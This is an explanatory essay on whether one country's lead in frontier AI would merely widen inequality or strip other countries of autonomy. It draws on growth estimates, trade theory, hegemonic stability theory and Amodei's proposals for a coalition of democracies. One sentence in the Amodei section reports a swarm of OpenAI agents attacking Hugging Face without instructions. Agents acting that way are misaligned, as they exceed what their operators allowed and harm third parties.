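# Would one country's dominance in AI be a catastrophe for the others, or only an inequality?

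## The question, and what a national lead in AI consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of it, and people who study AI governance disagree about how that will affect the countries that build none. Some expect a familiar inequality, like the one between rich countries and very rich ones. Others expect most countries to lose their independence.

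Tom Reed put the question to Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Leicht had been describing a bleak future for countries other than the US and China, and Reed wanted to know why it should be "so catastrophic". The US already outmatches most countries in most domains, he said, and they are "doing kind of fine", so why would an American lead in AI be bleak for France or England? Two minutes later he pressed the point. If American AI mostly speeds up research, Europeans get better and cheaper products from American firms, and their purchasing power probably rises. (Leicht's answer, that an early advantage can grow until other countries have no means of refusing what the US wants, is one of the three views below.)

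### How far ahead the United States already is

Reed's premise holds up. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, an infographic based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts, puts American output at $31.8 trillion, about 26% of the world total of $123.6 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives a slightly larger world total, $126.3 trillion, which would make the American share about 25%. These figures use market exchange rates. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is larger than America's by $11.7 trillion, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026).

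The American economy is also growing faster. The IMF expects growth in 2026 of 2.3% in the US, 0.9% in France and 0.8% in the United Kingdom. If the difference with France lasted, the American economy would take about fifty years to double relative to the French one, which would give a government time to notice and respond.

The gap is wider in military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the US spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, or 33% of the world total. That is 2.8 times what China spent, almost eleven times what the United Kingdom spent and fourteen times what France spent. The American share fell by 4.3 percentage points in a year, though, as other countries spent more and the US cut its military aid abroad, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending.

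At the end of June 2026, central banks held 56.7% of their foreign-currency reserves in dollars, 20.6% in euros and 2.1% in Chinese renminbi, according to IMF data in the Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?*. The dollar was on one side of 89.2% of currency trades in April 2025. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes in *De-dollarisation* that the dollar's share of reserves has fallen only slightly since 2015. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that a half-point change in that share hardly matters, because state banks and pension funds hold many dollars that reserve statistics don't include.

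But in finance the dependence is mutual. SWIFT, the network that connects the world's banks, operates under EU law, as do Euroclear and Clearstream, the two depositories that oversee the $16 trillion international bond market. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, EU investors held $2.1 trillion of American government debt at the end of 2025. These holdings give Europe influence but also make it vulnerable.

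So the US dominates by a wide margin, but its economic lead over Europe is growing slowly, and Europeans hold things that the US needs. Both facts plausibly help explain Reed's "kind of fine." Whether that judgment would still hold under an American lead in AI depends a good deal on whether both remain true.

### Who holds frontier AI

Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar. He cites a count for 2024 of forty notable models in the US, fifteen in China and three in Europe. Computing power is even more concentrated. As of May 2025, the US had about 75% of the performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. China had 15%, and all other countries together had roughly 10%.

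These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and a count of notable models gives a record-setting system the same weight as a respectable one. They are better evidence of how far the US and China lead other countries than of the gap between the two.

How close China is to the US depends on the measure. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure and twenty-four times the British one, according to the Stanford estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners*. That comparison overstates the American lead, because the Chinese state also invests heavily. China is level with the US or ahead in researchers, with Chinese organisations employing about 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%. China also generates twice as much electricity as the US, and data centres need a lot of it.

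None of this is easy to express as a number of months. In conversation, Reed and Leicht talked as though openly released models trail the best American ones by about four months, but neither gave a measurement.

The US lead is also a lead held by companies. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation, and compares the $109 billion of private investment with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The government does not automatically control what the companies have built. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Segal contrasts this with China, where he sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. It makes some difference to France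 whether it has to deal with a president, a chief executive or both.

### Having the best model, using AI widely, and controlling access

People often say that a country is "ahead in AI" without saying whether it has the best model, uses AI more than others do in its firms, hospitals and offices, or controls what AI other countries can use. Countries lead in one of these ways but not the others more often than one would expect.

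One measure of a country's position in AI is the share of its people who use it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft report that estimates this share for generative AI in the second half of 2025, with an average of 16.3% across the countries covered. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States, which has the best models in the world, ranked twenty-fourth. The measure is crude, because it counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses one for a week's work, but it shows that a country can adopt a technology quickly without having invented it. If the economic gains come mostly from use, France could benefit greatly from American models.

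The Emirates are enthusiastic about AI, but the US controls their supply of American chips. They needed Washington's permission to import them, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that even this was a stretch. The US can withhold three things from other countries. The first is advanced chips, a market dominated by the American company Nvidia. Leicht's rough guess is that a rival frontier project would need about 3 million chips from a recent Nvidia generation. The second is coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision and now do much of the work inside the leading AI companies. The third is access to the models themselves. When Reed and Leicht spoke, nobody could use Fable, an Anthropic model, because the US government feared what people might do with its hacking abilities. Leicht thought this was a poor example of discrimination against foreigners, since Americans had lost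 access too, but it showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market.

Companies can do some of this on their own. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

The US does not control the whole supply chain, however. Nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the Netherlands could seriously hinder those who build frontier models even though it builds none itself. South Korea and Japan supply memory and other chipmaking equipment, and China dominates the market in critical minerals that go into Nvidia's products.

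The distinction matters most for middle powers, which are countries with a strong economy or army but no frontier AI developer of their own, such as France, Japan or Canada. France does have an AI company, Mistral, but it is not at the frontier. China's distance from the American frontier depends largely on engineering, chips and money, while France's depends largely on whether it is allowed to use American models. If American companies release their newest model in France and the United States on the same day, French firms are not behind in what they can use. If Washington stops the sale, they have to fall back on whatever else they can get, possibly overnight.

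### Some terms

A lead is how far one country's best available AI is ahead of another's, measured in months or years. A gap is the difference in output, income or power between two countries. A gap can grow while the lead stays fixed. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. If output rises by 3% a year, the follower produces about 3% less than the leader. If output doubles every year, the follower produces half as much as the leader, even though the lead is still one year.

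A lead compounds when being ahead makes a country pull further ahead. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors to others through trade, copying, publication or theft, and it tends to work against compounding.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do practically all the work that people can do. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace. Researchers disagree about whether and when either will happen, and much of the debate about national leads is about the same question.

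The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a narrower term, "decisive economic advantage", for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore balance. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main rules under which other states live. This is less than domination, because a hegemon's allies may complain about the rules but still run their own affairs. Leverage is what a country can withhold or threaten in order to refuse another's demands, such as ASML's chipmaking machines in the case of the Netherlands.

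### A ladder of outcomes

"Bleak" covers a lot of ground. From the mildest to the worst, the outcomes for a country without the lead are roughly these:

1. A lag. The country gets new capabilities some months or years after the leader does, and otherwise carries on as before.
2. Lasting relative decline. Its share of world output and its influence shrink for decades, even if its people grow richer. It can still say no to the leader.
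3. Loss of autonomy. The state can no longer refuse a stronger state's demands at a bearable cost. The stronger state may not in fact demand very much.
4. Domination. The leader makes use of its position and decides matters that the weaker state used to decide for itself, such as its laws, its alliances or who holds its territory.
5. Permanent domination. The leader's rule becomes a lock-in, meaning an arrangement of power or values that those under it can no longer change, for a very long time or for good.

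Reed's challenge is strongest against anyone who infers a loss of autonomy from relative decline without explaining how one leads to the other. A country can be poorer than the US and still refuse its requests, as France has often done. A country could also lose its autonomy while remaining rich and well treated, and income statistics would not show the loss.

A country need not pass through every stage. If the leader quickly gained a decisive strategic advantage and chose to use it, the others could go from lagging to being dominated with little in between. Countries could also end up in different positions. The Netherlands, for example, might keep enough leverage to refuse American demands that Portugal could not. Anyone who claims there would be a catastrophe therefore has to specify whether it would be one for a single state, for most states or for humanity. If one state permanently dominated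 all the others, that would concern humanity as a whole, because no outside power would remain to correct the ruler's mistakes.

### Three views, and where they part

On the first view, other countries would lag behind the leader or at worst decline relative to it, but they would not be ruined. They would buy or copy what the leader invents, as they have with earlier technologies.

Defenders of the second view fear that a hostile state will dominate AI first. They think dominance by a friendly country is the best protection other countries have against that.

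Leicht belongs to the third camp, which holds that other countries would lose their independence. Its members can accept that Europeans might grow richer in absolute terms, but they worry about what a European government could still refuse.

The three views disagree on four points. The first is whether a lead compounds or erodes as the technology spreads. The second is whether other countries could still refuse the leader, and whether the leader would pressure them if they could not. The third is whether they could undo its dominance later, once they had seen what it was like. The fourth is which losses count as catastrophic, and more evidence about AI will not settle it. Two people could agree on exactly what would happen to France and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe, because one cares mainly about how well the French live and the other about whether they govern themselves.

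## The view that other countries would fall behind but not be ruined

The history since 1945 supports people who expect only an inequality. The United States has been the richest and best-armed country throughout that time, and several countries that lived under its dominance became rich themselves. They likewise expect AI to spread slowly enough for other countries to keep up, and they think countries that never reach the frontier will still gain by trading with the one that does.

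### Catching up under American dominance

The economist Angus Maddison estimated countries' output per head, adjusting for differences in prices. In 1950 it was a little under half the American level in Western Europe, about a fifth in Japan, and less than a tenth in South Korea. By 1973 Western Europe and Japan had both reached nearly 70%. South Korea started catching up later but had passed 60% by 2008.

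A country behind the technological frontier can copy the leader's methods, which is usually cheaper and faster than inventing new ones. Economists call the resulting growth catch-up growth. Japanese and South Korean firms bought or imitated foreign technology, paid wages far below American ones and sold much of what they made to Americans. American dominance didn't prevent this growth, and the American market helped it a good deal.

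Western Europe did not catch up fully. It was still at about 70% in 2008, hardly better than 35 years earlier. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. The fall was due partly to fast growth in poorer countries and partly to slow growth in Germany and many of its neighbours. This was lasting relative decline, the second step on the ladder of outcomes, but few Europeans would call those 45 years a catastrophe.

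Other countries did much worse. Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The Policy Center for the New South's *AI Exacerbates the Impacts of K-Shaped Developments in the World* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures showing that average income outside the US rose from 27% to 35% of the American level in the decade after 1999, but that the gap has widened again since 2010.

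The post-war record also depended on American choices. The United States wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, so it gave them aid, military protection and access to its market. Japan and West Germany are good evidence that a dominant country can let others catch up, but weaker evidence that it will do so when it has no such rival or sees the technology as a weapon.

### Inventing AI and using it

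Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change economies over decades, as electricity did. They use "normal" to cover technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They say that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes, and that the last is slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

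Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about how fast AI will change society and how to govern it. But if they are right, a lead of a few months in the best model shouldn't matter much. A hospital in Lyon and a hospital in Boston would both spend years changing their records, training and legal arrangements, and the Boston hospital would gain little from having had the model a few months earlier.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies a similar idea to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the rise of a great power depends mainly on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. Many historians think it depends on dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy.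 Ding credits its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring new machine tools into many industries. In the 1980s Japan seemed set to overtake the US because it dominated parts of the electronics industry. It never did, which Ding attributes to American firms' wider use of computers.

How firms use AI now gives this view some support. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, in which only 7% used AI significantly and 60% used it infrequently or not at all. The barrier firms cited most often was a lack of skills. The Council doubts that the US and China will necessarily gain the most. The gap between countries' models may also be small. A Microsoft report from November 2025, which the Council of Economic Advisers quotes, found that only seven countries had models in the world's top 200, but the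 last of the seven, Israel, was 11 months behind the American frontier.

This is a good argument for France, but an incomplete one. Building AI brings in money even before other sectors, such as hospitals, have reorganised to use it. According to the Policy Center for the New South, the AI part of the American economy grew by 31% in the first quarter of 2026, and the rest by 0.1%. Much of that growth is investment in data centres and equipment and may not last, but for now it gives the United States a boost that countries which only use AI do not get.

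The argument is also less reassuring for poor countries. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the difference in how heavily the two groups used them grew. In their model, these changes account for at least two thirds of the divergence in incomes since 1800. If using a technology well matters more than inventing it, the countries that have used technology least have the most to worry about. Low-income economies accounted for less than 1% of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, partly because many people there lack electricity.

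Ding's theory doesn't predict that the country that invents a technology will lose. He has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, and the US could be good at both. Reorganisation might also take years rather than decades if AI systems could do much of the work themselves, which would greatly affect whether an early lead grows or fades.

### What trade guarantees and what it does not

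Suppose the worst about the follower, that it is less productive than the leader at everything. It can still gain from trade, because of what economists call comparative advantage. An example with two countries and two products shows why:

| | Software per hour | Machines per hour | Software given up to make one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Follower | 1 | 4 | ¼ |

The leader makes more of both products in an hour. But it gives up 2 units of software for every machine it builds, while the follower gives up only a quarter of a unit. The follower therefore has a comparative advantage in building machines.

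Suppose the two countries trade one unit of software for one machine. The follower spends an hour building 4 machines and sells 2 of them, so it ends up with 2 machines and 2 units of software. Working alone for that hour, it could have made 2 machines and only half a unit of software. The leader spends 72 seconds making the software it trades, whereas building the 2 machines itself would have taken 144 seconds. Both countries would gain at any price between a quarter of a unit and 2 units of software per machine.

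The follower's gain doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. If AI makes the leader ten times better at both products, the costs in the last column stay the same. The two countries can keep trading at the old price, and the follower is no poorer than before. This is probably the best reason to think a country can be far behind without being ruined.

The follower's share of the total falls, however. Before the improvement, an hour of the follower's work bought 4 units of software, while an hour of the leader's work produced 100. Afterward, the follower's hour still buys 4, but the leader's produces 1,000. The follower's income drops from 1/25 of the leader's to 1/250, even though its people can afford exactly what they could before.

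The guarantee is also only that a country does no worse than it would without trade, which is a weak guarantee because every country today trades a lot. Suppose AI improves the leader's machine-building eightfold, to 400 an hour, and does nothing for its software. The leader now gives up a quarter of a unit of software for each machine it builds, the same as the follower, so neither gains by trading. An hour of work in the follower country used to buy 4 units of software. Now its people have to make their own, and an hour of work produces only 1. They are no worse off than if they had never traded, but much worse off than they were last year.

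A real country could be in this position if robots in rich countries could produce what it exports. Coefficient Giving sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would become more viable once machines do most physical work. It expects more demand for minerals, energy and tourism, which would help some poor countries but probably not most.

The theory also assumes that each country keeps its own land, energy and people. The follower's workers need food, power and somewhere to live. Foreign companies will outbid local farmers and factories for land and energy if they can earn more from them. The landowners who sell will do well, but people who own nothing may face higher prices for food and power without higher wages, even if the country gains on average. And if the leader seizes the land or energy, or gets it with threats, the theory of comparative advantage doesn't apply.

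### How large the inequality could be

The Council of Economic Advisers collects other economists' estimates of what AI could add to output. The lowest is about 1% over ten years, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Goldman Sachs expects 7% over the same period. The highest, from a working paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, is 20 to 45%. These estimates assume that AI can only partly replace human labour. The Council leaves AGI out of its paper, except to note a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which complete replacement brings growth of 45% a year.

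The Council work for an administration that wants American dominance in AI. They ask whether there will be a second Great Divergence, like the one between industrialising countries and the rest in the nineteenth century, but they don't model the gap between countries. Their figures do allow a rough upper limit on it. If the benefit were 7% and the US received all of it and France none, French output would fall by about 6.5% relative to American output over ten years. That is less than the gap that would open anyway if the two countries kept growing at the rates the IMF expects for 2026.

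At 45%, the relative fall would be 31%. If all of Western Europe fell that far from a starting point of about 70% of the American level, it would end up at a little under half, roughly where it stood in 1950. That would be a serious decline in Europe's standing, but it is hard to call it ruin when its people would still be several times richer than their grandparents were in 1950.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, includes differences between countries in a model of the world economy with several sectors. According to Wingender, one of the authors, the results depend on how much of a country's work AI can affect, how well prepared the country is and whether it can get the technology. The boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the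 gap but probably not close it.

In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues use data on 56 economies and 16 industries to reach a similar conclusion for the short run. Advanced economies do more of the office and knowledge work that generative AI is good at, so they are likely to gain more from it.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has the same worry but is less precise. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), it warns that countries start from very unequal positions and that AI could widen the gaps between them unless governments act. Writing for the agency's Asia-Pacific office, Schellekens (2025) sets out the argument in *The Next Great Divergence*. He begins with a caution about forecasts, recalling that Thomas Edison was sure films would make books obsolete.

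In all these studies, the main divide is between rich and poor countries, not between the United States and everyone else, and France and Japan are among the rich. So the estimates support the view that middle powers would face inequality at most, provided that AI stays well short of doing everything people do.

### A model in which machines do all the work

The most dramatic estimate drops that condition. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind Coefficient Giving's essay. It models an economy as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. In the model, firms give a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. As machines improve, they take over harder tasks, and growth speeds up because the shortage of human workers no longer limits what additional machines can produce.

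Poor countries reach each of these points later, partly because their wages are low. In the essay's example, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker earns $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker earns $2,000 and the employer would lose $48,000. Expensive loans and unreliable electricity add to the delay. If machines are ten times less cost-effective relative to workers in the poor country than in the rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country automates the same task about ten years later.

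The central scenario has these assumptions:

- Over 15 years, machines take over all the tasks that people still do in the frontier economies, including physical ones.
- Growth in those economies rises from 2% a year to 18%.
- Low- and middle-income countries other than China, with 5.4 billion people between them, get the same boost to growth ten years later. Without AI they would grow by 2.5% a year.

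The 18% comes from a numerical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Latham-Proença says it is not an empirical estimate. He bases the ten-year lag on Comin and Mestieri's work. Poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones about six to eight years after rich ones, and he adds a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively.

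The size of the gap depends on the full boost to annual growth, B, and the lag in years, D. Once both paths have received the full boost, income without the lag is e^(B×D) times income with it, where e is about 2.718. In the central scenario B is 0.16 and D is 10, so the factor is e^1.6, or 4.95. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay.

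The figure of a fifth compares these countries' income with what it would be if they adopted AI immediately, not with their present income. Under the model's equations, their average income rises from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 over the 25 years, despite the delay. It would reach about $7,800 with no AI boost and about $108,000 with no delay. Income in the delayed countries grows about fivefold, while income at the frontier grows more than twentyfold.

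The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The same formula gives these figures when one of them changes:

| Assumption changed | Income as a share of its no-lag level, once the gap stops widening |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Machines take over three quarters of the remaining human tasks | 36% |
| Machines take over half of them | 57% |
| Full automation brings growth of 10%, not 18% | 45% |
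| The lag is five years | 45% |
| The lag is one year | 85% |

Latham-Proença didn't have middle powers in mind, but the last row is probably closer to France's situation than the first. If French firms adopted AI a year after American ones, France would end up only about 15% short of where it could have been, even with complete automation. This assumes that France can keep buying the technology.

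The model leaves out trade, migration, capital flows and who owns the machines, any of which could narrow or widen the gap. It also includes nothing that would close the gap later. Coefficient Giving's essay considers several outcomes. The gap could stay where it is, close as the boost fades, or grow without limit if growth keeps accelerating. Poor countries could also catch up by growing faster than rich ones afterwards, but only if growth came from ideas they can copy freely rather than from expensive machines. Latham-Proença calls his central number "too fragile for a literal bet", which seems right, though a fixed lag does mean a larger gap when the frontier grows faster.

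Sceptics can fairly object that the scenario depends on robots doing nearly all physical work within 15 years. The essay concedes that its conclusion matters much less if robots can't do this. Poor countries could then specialise in physical products and sell them to rich countries where cheap software is plentiful, much as the follower sells machines in the trade example.

### Whether it would still be "only" an inequality

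For the middle powers, "inequality" describes the effect on income fairly well. On most published estimates they would gain from AI, and even under full automation a short lag would cost them a tolerable share of a much larger income. France could remain "kind of fine", in Reed's words, for a long time.

This view fits poor countries less well. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, their people become much richer, but the ratio between frontier incomes and theirs more than quadruples in 25 years. During the Industrial Revolution and its aftermath, the ratio between incomes in Britain and Mali took two centuries to grow fivefold. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in income for the developing world, more than a third of the world's current annual output. Some people would call a loss on that scale a catastrophe for most of the world's states even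 if nobody became poorer, while others would deny that missing out on a gain is a harm.

The post-war record is also a weak basis for reassuring countries that are still poor. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Coefficient Giving's essay, pointed out that the few countries to reach the frontier began by selling goods they could make cheaply because wages were low, and then reinvested what they earned. Machines that do low-wage work could close off that route. Japan and South Korea already have the factories, skills and savings they gained from it, but Ethiopia doesn't, and trade theory doesn't imply that another route will open.

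Most of these estimates assume that the leader is always willing to sell, so the lag in them comes from wages, skills, electricity and the cost of machines. That assumption matters more to France than any of the growth rates. If Washington restricted sales, the length of the lag would be a political choice, and a French government might have to make concessions to keep it at one year.

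## The view that a lead by a friendly country protects the rest

Whether the United States would restrict sales depends on who governs it and what they want from other countries. People who hold the second view care more about this than about growth rates. They expect some country to dominate AI whatever France does, and they think only the US and China realistically could. They conclude that France should hope America wins, because an American lead might reduce French independence somewhat, but a Chinese lead would probably reduce it much more.

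This argument bundles several claims together. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates them:

- AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good if the US got that advantage first.
- The US could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to get it is the best American option even after rivals react.

Most of the debate is about the last claim. People tend to assume the rest, including the claim that it would be good for the US to win, which matters most to other countries. A French minister could be certain that the US will win and still doubt that this is good for France.

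### Why a dominant state might be good for the others

Long before AI, scholars of international politics argued about whether a dominant country protects the others. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger claimed in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his account, a stabilising country keeps its market open when other countries can't sell their goods, lends abroad when private lenders stop, and supplies cash in a financial crisis. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He thought a dominant state, or hegemon, protects trade and enforces rules because the rules suit it, and that weaker states go along partly because they benefit too. Political scientists call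 this view hegemonic stability theory.

The theory depends on the leading country's size. Safe sea lanes benefit countries that don't pay for them, so each country is tempted to let others pay. If countries benefit in proportion to their output, the United States, with about 26% of world output, would gain by paying the whole cost of anything worth four times that cost to the world. A country with 3% would gain only if the benefit to the world were more than thirty times the cost. If AI raised the American share, the US would have even more reason to pay.

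Critics found two weaknesses in the theory during the 1980s. Duncan Snidal pointed out that a state strong enough to provide these services can also force others to pay for them, and may charge more than they are worth. Robert Keohane argued that countries can keep cooperating through international institutions after the hegemon weakens. The theory also relies heavily on two cases, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

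In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry tried to explain why a country that has just won a major war would accept limits on its own power. It could dominate the others or go home, but sometimes it sets up rules and alliances that give weaker states a say. Its restraint wins their consent, which is easier than forcing them to obey. It also expects its advantage to shrink, so while it is strong it has reason to create institutions that will still serve it later. Weaker states are more likely to believe promises of restraint from a democracy, because they can follow its debates and lobby its politicians.

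Ikenberry wasn't writing about AI, and AI could weaken the reasons he gives for a leading country to restrain itself. A country whose lead keeps growing has no decline to prepare for. If machines replaced its workers and soldiers, it would also need less consent from anyone. His account therefore gives other countries good reason to trust a leader with a modest or temporary advantage, but much less reason to trust one with the overwhelming advantage that some advocates of an American lead want.

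### The coalition of democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for an overwhelming US advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then produce decades of military progress in a few years. The first country to do this would have a "decisive economic and military advantage", and he wanted the US government to run the last stages of AI development as a national project, together with close allies. Once the US was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and the US would share its peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs, though nobody could make it keep that promise.

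Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version with more members the same year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw "no strong reason" to think AI would favour democracy by itself (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*), so he wanted democracies to form what he called an entente. They would secure the supply of chips, slow their adversaries' access to it, and use AI to achieve military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for support, until even the holdouts were better off accepting the offer than competing.

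In his 2026 essays, Amodei still supported a coalition of democracies but worried more about its members. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat of AI-powered tyranny and democracies with advanced AI second. He noted that safeguards were already eroding in some democracies, and compared democracies to an immune system, which is necessary but can attack the body. He still wanted to arm them with AI, but would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

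In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend each other with AI and spread its economic benefits among themselves. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression but would otherwise govern itself. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards. He wanted membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear. Those disadvantages could be severe, since he thinks a nation three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

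These terms would protect allies better than the 2024 version, because a country with its own chips and AI defences is better able to refuse demands than a country that rents everything from American firms. But Amodei doesn't explain who would judge whether a member met the standards, or what the others could do if the largest member stopped sharing. The day after he published the essay, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

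By September, Amodei also wanted AI development to slow down everywhere. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In January he had called himself a sceptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI. He came to favour slowing down because AI had begun to accelerate AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He still supports a US lead, which he thinks the country can keep while it slows down.

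In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, published *2028*, a policy paper that recommends tighter export controls so that the US and its allies can be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. It also claims that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. If the two countries are close to level, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

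Others expect the pursuit of a lead to make cooperation harder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, objects to the entente as a whole. He fears that China would respond with a similar effort, that both sides would neglect safety to win, and that they would lose control of what they built. That would be a catastrophe for humanity even if the winner had good intentions. The September essay can be read as a partial concession to this argument.

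Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain commercially from the export controls it recommends. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei does list AI companies among the threats. But a government such as France's or Indonesia's has reason to want someone who doesn't sell AI to reach the same conclusion.

### American policy and the Chinese alternative

The Trump administration puts less weight on shared values. The president says that "whoever wins AI, wins". His administration wants to lead in AI and also to achieve "global dominance through technology exports", as the Council of Economic Advisers put it. If ministries, banks and hospitals abroad run on American chips and models, American firms earn the money and American standards spread.

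Amodei and the administration both want to export to friendly countries, but he flatly rejects the idea that selling chips to China also helps America win. He compares such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He thinks the administration's allies in this argument treat AI like telecoms equipment, where market share matters most, when they should treat it more like nuclear weapons.

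The US government organises its partners mainly through Pax Silica, a group it leads whose members cooperate on AI supply chains. China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is meant to influence global rules for AI. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Kazakhstan belongs to both. Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan and 28 other countries, including Pakistan and Russia, became founding members of the Chinese organisation.

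Kazakhstan has a lot to offer. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and its government has signed a data-centre deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025, according to local officials. Other governments are trying something similar:

- Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to work with both sides.
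- Singapore, where Anthropic is opening an office, is considering joining it.
- In Saudi Arabia, the company Humain has built a platform on an open Chinese model, while the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips.

The Chinese government presents itself as the more open provider. Its embassy in Washington told reporters that AI "should not be owned by major countries". This claim has some basis. Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download, and a country that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to worry that the developer will switch it off. AidData, an American research group, counts at least 77 low- and middle-income countries where China has financed projects that involve AI. For a ministry in Zambia, a cheap model that it can keep may be worth more than the world's best model offered on terms that Washington can change.

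China's openness may not last, though. Anthropic, a competitor, observes that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves. China also has good reason to be generous while it is behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing courts other countries because it needs to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. If China took the lead, it would need other countries' goodwill less. And a country that has downloaded a model still needs chips to run it and, before long, a better model to replace it.

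The US State Department wants to limit this hedging. It has said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. If it enforces that rule, Kazakhstan may have to choose between Pax Silica and those initiatives.

The hedging is some evidence against the view that an American lead protects everyone else. Kazakhstan and Indonesia evidently don't want to rely only on American friendship, and they get better offers because two suppliers compete for them. A decisive American victory would end that competition even if the Americans remained friendly. Defenders of the view can answer that hedging works only while nobody has won, and that if one side is going to win anyway, the countries in the middle should care a great deal which one it is.

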